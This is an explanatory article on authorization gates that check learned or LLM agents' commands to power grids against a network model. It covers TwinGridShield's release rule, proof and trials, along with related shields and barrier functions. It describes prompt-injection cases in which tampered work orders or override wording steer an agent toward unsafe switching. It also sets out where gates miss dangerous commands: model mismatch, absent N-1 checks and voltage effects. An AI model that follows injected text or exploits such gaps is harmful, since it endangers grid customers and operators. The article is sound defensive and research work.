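# Authorizing AI commands on the power grid: what a safe-by-construction approach would require in practice

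## Who issues commands on a power grid today, and what would change if a learned agent did?

An electricity grid is a network of generators, lines, transformers and customers in which supply has to match demand from one second to the next. A command, here, is any request that changes the grid's physical state, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting off part of the load. Control software has run large parts of the grid for decades, but almost every command comes from either a person in a control room or a fixed procedure that engineers wrote in advance. Researchers now propose that commands could also come from a learned agent, which is software whose decisions come from a trained model. The model may be a reinforcement-learning policy, which a computer tunes by trial and error in simulation, or a large language model (LLM) that calls other programs as tools.

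One way to let a learned agent command the grid without trusting it is to place a separate authorization gate between the agent and the equipment, and let only the gate release commands. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built such a gate and tested it on a simulated network of 14 nodes. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines the case where the agent and the gate rely on the same corrupted data. The idea is still at the stage of preprints and small test grids, and it would have to fit into the way operators run a grid now.

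### How operators keep a grid within its limits

Most of the electricity on a conventional grid comes from heavy generators that spin in step, at 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most other places. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Operators treat a deviation of a few hundredths of a hertz as ordinary and one of half a hertz as an emergency. Texas had such an emergency in February 2021. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* reports that demand reached 69 gigawatts, against a typical winter peak of 57. Power stations were failing in the cold at the same time, and the operators had to order utilities to disconnect customers because they had no other way to restore the balance.

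Besides balancing supply and demand, operators must keep current and voltage within limits. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and equipment malfunctions if voltage strays too far from its nominal value (the usual limit is about 5 percent). Operators cannot choose the path power takes, because it divides among all available lines according to their electrical properties. Disconnecting one line immediately shifts its flow onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that the loss of any single element would leave the rest within limits, a rule engineers call N-1.

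The control room's view of all this comes through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Devices in substations report breaker positions, flows and voltages every few seconds, and the same system carries commands back. The reports are noisy, some are missing, and they do not all refer to the same instant. Every minute or few, a program called the state estimator looks for the set of voltages $x$ that best explains the measurements $z$:

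$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the reading that the network model predicts for instrument $i$ if the grid is in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the error to expect from that instrument. The result is the state estimate, the voltages and flows that best fit the readings. A large difference between $z_i$ and $h_i(\hat{x})$ suggests a faulty instrument or a wrong model. Other software then removes lines and generators from the model one at a time and lists the losses that would violate a limit.

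Automatic generation control (AGC) trims the balance. Every few seconds a computer works out the area control error, the amount by which one operator's area is producing too much or too little:

$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B(F_A - F_S)$$

$NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, and $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $B$ is a negative constant, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much the area should help when the frequency moves. Suppose $B$ is −100, exports are exactly on schedule and the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. The error is then −20 megawatts, and AGC raises the total output of the participating generators by about 20 megawatts without anyone approving the change.

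AGC is one of several automatic layers, and some of them are much faster. The times below are typical values, which vary between grids.

| Source of the command | What it does | Typical time | What determines the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Opens breakers around a short circuit | Tens of milliseconds | Fixed settings in a local device |
| Remedial action scheme | Disconnects chosen generators or load after a listed event | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Logic that engineers programmed for that event |
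| Generator governor | Adjusts one machine as the frequency moves | Seconds | A fixed control law |
| Automatic generation control | Adjusts many generators to restore balance | Every few seconds | The formula above |
| Economic dispatch | Sends generators new output targets | About every five minutes | An optimization program, under operators' supervision |
| Control-room operator | Switches lines, orders generation changes, adjusts voltage, orders load shedding | Minutes to hours | A person, working largely from written procedures |

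A remedial action scheme responds automatically to failures that engineers have planned for. If they know that losing two particular lines would leave a power station with no adequate way to deliver its output, they can program a scheme to disconnect some of its generators as soon as both lines fail, because there is no time to ask anyone. Load shedding can be ordered by operators or happen automatically, since relays also disconnect customers when the frequency falls below a set value.

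Grids already use automatic commands. For each automatic row in the table, engineers can state, before they switch the scheme on, the conditions under which it acts and the command that follows, or at least the exact problem that a program solves and the constraints it must respect. A learned agent's behaviour depends instead on its trained parameters, and nobody can tell from them what it will do in a state it has not encountered. Most proposals would also have the agent issue the commands in the last row of the table, which are the most varied and depend most on context. If the agent is an LLM, it also reads work orders, alarm comments and vendor documents, so a sentence typed into a ticket can cause a line to open.

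### Where learned systems stand in 2025 and 2026

Grid operators already use learned models daily for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that serves about 90 percent of Texas's load, lists two such tools in service. One predicts how much energy the system's batteries hold and the other how much power large flexible loads will draw, for the next two hours, the next day and the next week. A third tool, still in development, searches for wrong prices in the real-time market. ERCOT is building it because it traced most pricing anomalies to bad input data in its dispatch program, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A program with fully documented logic still gives wrong answers when its inputs are wrong, and a learned agent would have the same problem.

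ERCOT lists anything closer to a command as a possible future use, including LLMs that read telemetry and recommend load shedding in an emergency. It partly attributes slow adoption to the difficulty of explaining a model's output. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, was also cautious after its first experiments and wrote that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (PJM, 2024).

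AI assistants for grid operators are mostly prototypes. Kroposki, of the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, presents two tools. eGridGPT combines an LLM with grid simulations, and an alarm tool proposes steps such as rerunning a power-flow study or redispatching generation, then waits for a yes or no. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools with a similar purpose in the laboratory's operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Perhaps the most ambitious project of this kind involves Siemens Energy, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission. They plan to have AI generate and rank switching options that relieve congested lines, the trade magazine POWER reported in July 2026. The project has a first-phase award for an open-source prototype,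 and a human operator is to review each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

A wider view comes from joint guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, with partner agencies in five other countries or their own. The guidance sorts established and potential uses of AI in critical infrastructure by level of control:

| Level | Example uses of AI in the guidance |
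|---|---|
| Field devices (sensors, actuators) | Source of training data |
| Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| Local supervision, including SCADA | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| Site-wide supervision | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| Business networks | LLMs and agents for workflow and data analysis |

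Agents and LLMs appear only in the bottom row, furthest from the equipment. The second row deserves more attention, because a model inside a local controller may well act without anyone confirming its actions. The guidance names no utility that does this, and it covers water and industrial plants as well as electricity.

Research has gone further than practice. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to correct voltages and tested it on a standard 14-node model with tens of thousands of scenarios. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, tested theirs on the model that ISO New England uses for its own grid. After training, the agent cleared the voltage violations in a single step in all 5,000 test scenarios,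 which covered ten combinations of line outages it had not seen. But it was tested only on a model, and Shi and colleagues call practical deployment "nascent". *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers built with the French, British and German operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, suggests that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty, long horizons and hard physical limits of real systems. LLM agents are at an earlier stage still. Rafy counts four that can execute actions, and none is reported to have a deterministic check of an action's physical consequences before release. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* describes frameworks of this type as connecting to simulation programs such as pandapower and OpenDSS.

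None of these documents describes a grid operator that lets a learned agent issue commands without human confirmation. This is weak evidence that no such operator exists, because the documents leave gaps. They are mostly American and contain little about China, although Diao's team worked at an American research arm of State Grid Corporation of China. They also contain little about vendors' local controllers or systems on the customer's side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that learned systems on the customer's side already adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings automatically, which changes the load on the grid even though no control room sends the instruction.

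### The case for letting an agent act, and for keeping it advisory

The usual argument for more automation is the grid's scale. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER, counts some 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire in the US system. He says there are billions of plausible future scenarios, of which operators study a handful. At ERCOT, one of the main optimization studies takes so much computing time that staff have to limit how many cases they run in real time. Another argument is the load on operators. Kroposki gives a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing cognitive burden among the problems that AI might ease.

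Most of this, however, is an argument for faster study and better summaries. An agent can screen a million scenarios without authority to open a breaker. Only the argument from speed bears directly on who issues the command, and relays and remedial action schemes already handle the fastest responses. That leaves situations that require a response within a few seconds to a few minutes, involve many devices, and that no engineer programmed for in advance. A person is too slow for these, and a fixed scheme does not fit them. The case for unattended action largely depends on how often a grid is in such situations and how much damage a good agent would prevent. These are empirical questions, and none of the documents above gives a figure.

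The case for advisory use starts with reliability. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and that where AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. They add that people who rely on such systems lose the skill to run equipment by hand. RAND ran thousands of simulations in which it gave AI to more and more of the operators on a grid. Past some point the grid as a whole did worse, because the operators without AI could not make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The result comes from simulations in a working paper, but it suggests that testing one agent alone may miss part of the danger.

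Keeping a human in the loop is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an operator who faces an alarm every few seconds, and whose assistant has been right all month, will tend to approve its suggestions. In discussing automation bias, Rafy argues that repeated suggestions can shift the real decision to the machine without any change in the formal rules. If so, advisory systems would also benefit from an independent check on each command.

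### What "safe by construction" means

Here, a way of controlling the grid is safe by construction if the agent may propose any command and safety follows from the gate's rule for releasing commands. Roughly, the gate releases a command only when a model of the grid predicts that every written limit will still hold afterwards. The argument for safety should hold even if the agent is incompetent or under an attacker's influence. Substations have long used a similar but more limited safeguard, an interlock that keeps a disconnector (a switch that cannot safely break a heavy current) from opening under load, whoever gave the order.

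Shi and colleagues train their agent by rewarding it when all voltages lie between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value and penalizing it otherwise, with a large penalty if the simulated power flow breaks down. This training makes bad commands rarer, but it does not stop the ones the agent still issues.

Testing an agent gives evidence about how often it fails. If Shi and colleagues' 5,000 scenarios were independent draws from the conditions the agent will meet in service, zero failures would put the failure rate below about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For an agent that acts every five minutes, that bound still allows about 63 failures a year. But the scenarios do not meet that assumption, because they come from ten outage cases on one model. An attacker who can influence the agent's input will also look for the cases that the testers left out.

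Access control establishes who sent a command. It remains necessary, but an authorized agent can send a disastrous command. In Rafy's example, a tampered work order instructs the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The sender is legitimate and the command is well formed, but it may still cut off part of the network. Checks on wording or format don't reliably catch such commands. In one of Rafy's simulations, a generator of proposals that deliberately favoured unsafe actions produced 421 of them in 500 trials. A format check let all 421 through, and a simple text filter, which looked for a few visible signs of an attack, let through 210. Whether a command is safe depends on what it would do to the grid in its present state, and a gate can judge that only as well as its model, measurements and list of limits allow.

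## How does an authorization gate work, and what does its proof establish?

TwinGridShield, the gate in Rafy's simulations, sits between an LLM agent and the interface that sends commands to the equipment. The agent has no credentials for that interface and can only submit proposals to the gate.

### The path of a command

The agent must submit its proposal in one of four forms: set a generator to a given output, open a given line, disconnect a given fraction of the load at a given bus, or do nothing. (A bus is a node of the network, where lines, generators and customers connect.) The gate rejects free text and checks that the generator, line or bus exists and that the number is in the permitted range. In Rafy's test, this format check alone stopped none of the unsafe proposals.

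Next the gate takes a read-only snapshot of the state estimate, applies the command to the snapshot and uses the network twin, a computer model of the grid, to compute the flows that would result. The LLM has no part in this computation. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends the same division for grid agents in general. The language model may plan and explain, but a solver should compute the physical quantities.

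TwinGridShield's twin uses DC power flow, which despite its name is a simplified description of alternating-current grids. It assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value, that lines lose no power and that neighbouring buses differ little in voltage angle. The angle is how far a bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of a common reference, and power flows from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind. Under these assumptions the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in angle between its ends:

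$$p = A^{\mathsf T} B A\,\theta, \qquad f = B A\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ lists the angles, $p$ the power that enters the network at each bus (negative where customers draw power) and $f$ the flows on the lines. The matrix $A$ records which two buses each line joins. The diagonal matrix $B$ holds each line's susceptance, the power the line carries per unit of angle difference. The twin solves the first equation for $\theta$ and gets the flows from the second. One generator, the slack generator, makes up any difference between supply and demand, so a command that cuts load or changes another generator's output also changes the slack generator's output.

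The gate then tests whether the predicted state $x$ lies in the safe set $S$, the states that satisfy every limit written into the gate:

$$S=\{x:\; C(x)=1,\;\; -R_k\le f_k\le R_k,\;\; g_i^{\min}\le g_i\le g_i^{\max},\;\; L(x)\le L^{\max}\}$$

$C(x)=1$ means that the network is still in one piece and the equations have a solution. $R_k$ is the rating of line $k$, which applies in both directions, and the output $g_i$ of each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum. $L(x)$ is the amount of load cut off, with one budget for the total and another for critical loads. The release rule is then short. If $\mathrm{twin}(x,a)$ is the state that the twin predicts after command $a$, the gate releases the command when

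$$G(x,a)=1 \iff a \text{ is well formed and } \mathrm{twin}(x,a)\in S.$$

If the gate refuses a command, the equipment stays as it was. The gate outputs a machine-readable list of the limits the command would have violated and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

The gate also logs every decision. A record $r_t$ holds a digest of the grid's state, the command, the result and the reason. A hash function combines this record with the previous entry's digest to produce a new digest, $h_t = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{t-1}, r_t)$. Anyone who alters an old record therefore changes every digest after it. An intruder with full access could recompute the whole chain, so the method depends on a trusted copy of some later digest, which Rafy calls a checkpoint. The log helps investigators after an incident but does not affect which commands the gate releases.

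Rafy assumes an attacker who can write the text that the agent reads and who knows the four command forms. The attacker cannot reach the equipment directly or tamper with the gate, the state estimate, the network model or the list of limits. The gate does not try to detect attacks and treats the agent as a source of arbitrary well-formed commands. An attacker can still obtain any command that the rule permits. Since the safe set allows some load shedding, the attacker can cut off customers for no reason, up to the budget.

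### An example with three buses

Take three buses joined by three identical lines, each with a rating of 100 MW. A generator at bus 1 produces 90 MW, customers at bus 3 use all of it, and bus 2 has neither generation nor load. Every line has the same susceptance $b$. With the angle at bus 3 set to zero as the reference, the first equation becomes

$$2\theta_1-\theta_2 = 90/b, \qquad -\theta_1+2\theta_2 = 0,$$

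which gives $\theta_1=60/b$ and $\theta_2=30/b$. The flow on line 1–3 is therefore 60 MW, and lines 1–2 and 2–3 carry 30 MW each. The route through bus 2 consists of two lines in a row, so it takes half as much power as the direct line.

Now the agent proposes to open line 1–3. The twin removes the line from its copy of the grid and solves the power flow again. All 90 MW must go through bus 2, but both remaining lines stay under 100 MW, so the gate releases the command.

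Suppose instead that load and generation are both 110 MW. No line is overloaded at first, with about 73 MW on line 1–3 and 37 MW on each of the other two. But opening line 1–3 would put 110 MW on each of the others, so the gate rejects the command and lists lines 1–2 and 2–3 as 10 MW over their ratings. The agent sent the same command in both cases, so no check on its wording or format could have distinguished them.

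Before the switching approved at 90 MW, the grid could lose any one line and still supply bus 3 within the ratings. Afterwards, a fault on either remaining line blacks out bus 3. An operator who follows the N-1 rule would therefore refuse the command, but TwinGridShield releases it because N-1 is not on its list of limits. A gate could include the rule by rerunning the twin with each remaining element removed in turn, and Rafy names this kind of contingency analysis as future work.

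### The proposition and its three assumptions

Rafy's formal claim, Proposition 1, rests on these assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment executes only commands that the gate has released.
3. The twin exactly predicts the quantities that appear in the safe set.

Under these assumptions, no released command produces a modelled next state outside $S$. If the gate releases $a$, then $G(x,a)=1$, so $\mathrm{twin}(x,a)\in S$ by the release rule. By the third assumption, the real next state has the same flows, generator outputs and shed load as $\mathrm{twin}(x,a)$, so it also lies in $S$. By the first two assumptions, no command reaches the equipment unless the gate releases it.

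The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so it still holds after the vendor replaces the agent's trained model with a new one.

If "modelled" in the conclusion refers only to the state inside the twin, the proposition follows almost at once from the release rule, because the gate has just checked that state. The third assumption turns it into a claim about the real grid. Engineers can establish the first two assumptions by controlling credentials and wiring, though closing every way around the gate is hard. The third can never hold exactly, since DC power flow leaves out losses and voltages. Suppose the true load at bus 3 is 105 MW and the state estimate puts it at 95. The gate predicts 95 MW on the path through bus 2 and releases the command, but the real lines carry 105. The gate has followed its rule, and the proposition gives no protection. When Rafy deliberately made the model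 differ from the simulated grid, the gate released up to 30 percent of unsafe commands.

The proof also works under a weaker assumption about the twin. *CommonPower*, a software library for safe learning in energy systems, requires the safety model to produce more behaviours than the real system (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024). A twin built this way would predict a set of possible next states instead of a single one, and the gate would release a command only if the whole set lies in $S$. The proof then requires only that the real outcome is in the set. Engineers can hope to justify that assumption with data, but a larger set also makes the gate refuse more safe commands.

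The proposition is limited in two further ways that better prediction would not fix. It covers only the grid limits that someone wrote into $S$, as the N-1 case shows. It also covers only a command's effect on the next state. If the gate approves opening line 1–3 when the load is 90 MW and the load rises to 110 MW an hour later, the path through bus 2 overloads without any new command. To prevent this, the safe set would have to contain only states from which the grid can stay within its limits later on.

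### What the 1,000 trials tested

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus grid, a standard research model with five generators and 20 lines. For each trial, the program created a new operating state by scaling the total load to between 82 and 108 percent of its base value and varying four buses separately. The model has no useful line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating at 1.35 times its base-case flow, with a minimum of 25 MW. These ratings make the limits matter in the test, but they don't describe real equipment.

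No language model took part. In place of one, Rafy used a random generator of proposals, set to choose an unsafe command with probability 0.84 in the 500 trials that represented an attack and 0.06 in the 500 that did not. When it chose an unsafe command, it picked from the eight most severe violations available. Rafy then put the same proposals through four policies:

| Policy | Unsafe commands executed in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe executions in all 1,000 trials | Safe commands refused in trials without an attack | 95th-percentile time |
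|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 | 46.1% | 0 | 0.31 ms |
| Format check | 421 | 46.1% | 0 | 0.48 ms |
| Text filter | 210 | 25.0% | 0 | 0.41 ms |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.44 ms |

The 84 percent figure is therefore a setting of the experiment, and Rafy warns several times against quoting it as the rate at which injected text fools a language model.

The text filter caught attacks that used role-play or openly instructed the model to override the rules, but missed those that used disguised wording or a tampered procedure. Direct execution let through 461 unsafe commands overall, 40 of them in trials without an attack. The text filter also let through all 40, because there was no attack text to find. A gate that examines consequences applies the same test to honest mistakes and malicious proposals. Of the gate's 461 refusals, 330 were for overloaded lines, 66 for splitting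 the network and 65 for excessive load shedding.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. To decide which proposals were truly unsafe, Rafy used the same DC model, state, ratings and limits that the gate uses. In the three-bus grid, this would mean that the label "unsafe" and the gate's refusal both come from asking whether the same computed flow exceeds 100 MW. The two can disagree only if the program has a bug. The experiment thus shows that the software conforms to its own rule, and Rafy describes it this way. That is worth knowing about safety software, but it isn't a measurement of how often the gate would be wrong on a real grid. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0 to 0.76 percent, allows for the limited number of trials and for nothing else. (Counted over only the 421 unsafe proposals, the upper end is about 0.9 percent.)

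The gate took a median of 0.18 milliseconds per decision on a 14-bus grid. This is encouraging, but a real transmission model has thousands of buses, and a check that included voltages or line outages would take longer.

### Earlier gates

Computer security researchers had a theory of such gates long before language models. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can stop it. Such a monitor can enforce a rule whose violation occurs at a definite moment, such as "no line exceeds its rating". It cannot enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the return of power to bus 3, because it can never establish that the requirement has failed. A gate can therefore block some harmful commands, but it cannot ensure that the agent does anything useful.

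Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) set out the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, well-verified one. The complex controller runs the plant as long as the plant stays in a region from which the simple controller could still rescue it. When the plant is about to leave that region, the simple controller takes over. The safe set thus depends on what the simple controller can do, and the plant always has a fallback. TwinGridShield passes a refused command to a person or another controller, but Rafy doesn't model what they do next.

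Mashima, Chen and colleagues describe the closest earlier design for the power grid in *Securing Substations through Command Authentication Using On-the-fly Simulation of Power System Dynamics*. They were responding to the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016. In the 2015 attack, intruders used a control-centre computer to open large numbers of breakers. A gateway in each substation briefly holds every incoming command while a separate computer simulates the next 30 seconds with and without it, using measurements the computer collects itself from the network traffic. The gateway cancels the command if it makes grid conditions worse in the simulation.

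Their simulations show why a steady-state check, which is all that DC power flow provides, can miss a dangerous command. In a 37-bus model, they disconnected one generator. Once the grid had settled, all voltages were normal and the most heavily loaded line was at 81 percent of its rating, so a check of the final state would find nothing wrong. But before the grid settled, the frequency fell to 58.62 hertz and stayed below 59 hertz for more than seven seconds, when the standard they cite allows only a tenth of a second.

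The fuller check takes longer. Simulating and evaluating one command took 0.86 seconds, and the researchers allow about one second to leave a margin. But in the worst outage they studied, the grid could tolerate a delay of only about 0.9 seconds in recovery commands, so some commands would have to go through unchecked. A 2,000-bus model needed on the order of ten seconds. The check flagged 83 of 100 randomly injected commands and none of the genuine recovery commands. The 17 it missed did not destabilize the simulated grid.

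Mashima and colleagues also judge a command differently when the grid is already in an emergency. Suppose a fault disconnects line 1–3 in the three-bus example while the load is 110 MW, which overloads the other two lines. The agent proposes to disconnect 5 MW of load. TwinGridShield's rule refuses the command because 105 MW is still above the rating. A rule that compares the outcomes with and without the command accepts it because 105 MW overloads the lines less than 110 MW. An emergency is when an operator would least want a useful command refused, but Rafy's experiment provides little evidence about such cases because it was designed to compare policies on grids in normal operation.

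### Correcting a command instead of refusing it

A gate can also change the proposal. In the emergency above, it could disconnect 10 MW instead of 5, which is the smallest change that brings the lines back within their ratings. In general, the gate replaces the agent's command $a$ with the command $u$ that solves

$$\min_u \|a-u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{twin}(x,u)\in S.$$

If $a$ is already safe, the solution is $a$ itself and the gate leaves the command unchanged. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of gate a shield, a name that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues established in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield either limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards.

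Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, applied the correction to a microgrid, a small local network with its own renewable generation and batteries. The agent decides when to charge and discharge the batteries and when to buy and sell energy. The microgrid must be able to survive for a set time if its connection to the outside grid fails. To find the safe set, they work backwards from the end of such an outage and compute which battery levels would be enough at each step. Selling too much stored energy can leave the batteries outside this set even if the command breaks no limit when it is issued, so this gate, unlike TwinGridShield, checks several steps ahead.

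Batteries and generators can move by small amounts, but a breaker is either open or closed, so the gate needs another definition of "nearest" for switching commands. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) chooses from a small list prepared in advance, picking the safe option that differs from the proposal in the fewest control settings. In simulations of a 14-bus grid, with runs of at most 200 steps, an unshielded agent lasted 164 steps on average and the same kind of agent with the shield lasted 188. Apparently random proposals behind the shield lasted 102. A gate that checks one step ahead does not keep a grid running when the proposals are bad, probably because a series of individually acceptable commands can lead to a state where no option on the list is safe.

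A gate that corrects commands also becomes a controller. When TwinGridShield rejects a command, the equipment does nothing new. When a correcting gate disconnects 10 MW although the agent asked for 5, the extra 5 MW comes from the gate's optimization program, so engineers must trust that program too.

### A barrier for the frequency limit

Frequency needs a different test from line flows, because it can be within its limit and rising too fast to stop. Control barrier functions deal with this by limiting how fast the grid may approach the edge of the safe set. Let $d$ be the deviation from nominal frequency and $F$ the largest deviation permitted. The function

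$$h = F^2 - d^2$$

is positive inside the limit and zero on it. The gate allows a command only if $h$ shrinks no faster than in proportion to its own size:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that engineers choose. This is enough to keep the frequency within its limit. The condition makes $h e^{\alpha t}$ a quantity that never decreases, because its derivative is $(\dot h+\alpha h)e^{\alpha t}\ge 0$. So $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, and if $h$ starts above zero it stays above zero.

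Since $\dot h = -2d\dot d$, the condition for the frequency is

$$2d\,\dot d \le \alpha\,(F^2-d^2).$$

The rate $\dot d$ is roughly $60\,\Delta P/(2H)$ on a 60-hertz grid when generation exceeds demand by a share $\Delta P$ of the generators' capacity. $H$ is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply their full output. The table uses $F=0.4$ hertz, $\alpha=1$ per second and $H=5$ seconds, and ignores damping.

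| Frequency above nominal | Fastest further rise allowed | Largest surplus of generation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 Hz | 0.75 Hz per second | 12.5% of capacity |
| 0.30 Hz | 0.12 Hz per second | 1.9% |
| 0.39 Hz | 0.01 Hz per second | 0.2% |
| 0.40 Hz | 0 | 0 |

If an agent proposed a 5 percent surplus, the gate would allow it at 0.10 hertz. At 0.30 hertz, the gate would either block the command or reduce the surplus to 1.9 percent.

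Mohamed, Nguyen and Kundur (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Automatic Generation Control*, built a gate of this kind for an agent that takes over automatic generation control. The gate applies a logarithmic version of the barrier to the frequency that a linear model predicts half a second ahead. Their simulated grid has two areas, each with a thermal and a hydro generator, and the agent acts every two seconds. In one demonstration, they sent a generator a wrong signal, which would have pushed the frequency more than 0.5 hertz above nominal. The gate levelled the signal off, and the frequency stayed within the limit, even when the load later changed by 2 percent. They then trained the agent for about 1,000 episodes, ending an episode whenever the barrier blocked a command. This happened a few times early in training, and the frequency never broke its limit. But the simulated grid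 was linear, as the barrier assumes, so the result is similar to Rafy's matched-model test. Mohamed and colleagues leave non-linear behaviour and larger systems to future work.

The derivation above also simplifies the physics by treating a command as if it changed the power balance immediately. A new setpoint actually moves a governor and a valve first, then the turbine's power and only then the frequency, so the command does not appear in $\dot d$. The gate has to differentiate $h$ several times before it reaches a quantity that the command affects. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) develops the theory for this. It also keeps the network equations in the model, whereas earlier barrier methods tended to eliminate them along with the voltages that operators want to limit. Before operation, a second program computes an outer bound on every path the controlled grid could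 take under a stated range of disturbances. The paper demonstrates the approach on a two-area model and a 39-bus model. But the theory holds only between switching events and while no device reaches a hard limit. Opening a breaker is a switching event, so the barrier cannot replace a power-flow check for the switching commands in the three-bus example.

Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, puts a check on flows and a check on frequency one after the other. The agent is a Decision Transformer, a network of the type behind language models that predicts the next control action from recent states and a target score. Shamseldein trained it on 12 hours of simulated generation control, on a 140-bus model of the north-eastern American grid with 48 generators. The first check estimates the new line flows from the measured ones:

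$$P_{\text{new}} \approx P_{\text{measured}} + M\,\Delta P_{\text{gen}}$$

The matrix $M$ contains the share of each change in generation that flows on each line. In the three-bus grid, two thirds of any extra power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 flows on line 1–3. This check also limits how fast generators may change their output. The second check treats all generators as one rotating mass and predicts the frequency over the next second. It rejects a proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 hertz or change faster than 0.5 hertz per second. After a rejection, ordinary generation control takes over, much like the fallback controller in Simplex. The checks and the agent together take about 10 milliseconds.

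In the main test, the checks rejected 0.78 percent of the agent's proposals. The rate was that low only near the training conditions, in which the grid had been modified to have about 40 percent less inertia. On the original grid, the checks rejected 99.9 percent. They also rejected every proposal from an early version of the agent, which proposed absolute outputs instead of changes. In such cases, the grid stayed within its limits because the old controller was running it. This is a good result for the gate, but it doesn't show that the agent is useful in those cases.

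Shamseldein reports that the new controller reduced the accumulated area control error by more than 99 percent, but cautions that this figure can mislead because ordinary control had already kept the error close to zero. The simulation forces supply and demand to balance at every step, which holds the frequency near 60 hertz whatever the controller does, so the frequency check had little opportunity to fail. The check also treats all generators as one, so it cannot detect groups of generators in different regions swinging against each other. Shamseldein leaves that kind of instability for a more detailed twin.

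## How far can the gate's model be from the real grid?

TwinGridShield's proof requires the twin to predict a command's effects exactly, and no model of a grid does. The twin leaves out some physics, some of its numbers may be wrong, and its program may implement the equations incorrectly. Engineers can add missing physics if they accept longer computing times. But even with the most detailed model, the gate will still approve overloads if a line rating in the model is too high.

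### Physics missing from the twin

The most obvious omission in a DC model is voltage. Most equipment on an alternating-current grid draws both active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle. Reactive power delivers no net energy, but it adds to the current in a line and usually lowers the voltage at the far end.

Suppose the customers at bus 3 of the three-bus grid draw 30 megavars (the unit of reactive power) along with their 90 MW. In the scale that engineers use, with 100 MW as the unit, this gives $P=0.9$ and $Q=0.3$. Let each line have a reactance of 0.1, so the path through bus 2 has $X=0.2$. If the generator holds bus 1 at its nominal voltage and line 1–3 is open, the voltage $V$ at bus 3 satisfies

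$$V^4-(1-2QX)\,V^2+X^2(P^2+Q^2)=0.$$

The solution is a voltage of about 0.91 of nominal, well below the usual limit of 0.95. With line 1–3 closed, it was 0.98. The low voltage also raises the current on the two remaining lines to about 104 percent of what they would carry at 100 MW and nominal voltage. The DC gate predicts 90 MW, finds no violation and releases the command. If the load grew in the same proportions beyond about 180 MW, the equation would have no solution, because this path cannot deliver more power. Engineers call this voltage collapse, and the DC gate's model cannot show it because the DC equations have a solution at any load.

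An AC power flow would catch both problems. Rafy lists voltage, reactive power, dynamic stability and cascades among the effects that TwinGridShield does not evaluate. Each needs its own check:

| Missing from the DC check | Check that covers it | Cost in computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage and reactive power | AC power flow | Typically a few rounds of solving a larger set of equations, instead of one |
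| Loss of a further component (N-1) | Power flow repeated with each line and generator removed in turn | 25 extra solutions on the 14-bus grid, thousands on a large one |
| Frequency and stability after the command | Simulation of the following seconds | In Mashima and colleagues' tests, 0.86 seconds on 37 buses and on the order of ten seconds on 2,000 |
| Protection behaviour | The same simulation with relay settings included | Little extra time, but engineers need the correct settings of every relay that may act |
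| Cascades, in which each disconnection overloads the next line | A new calculation after every further disconnection | Grows with the number of sequences studied |

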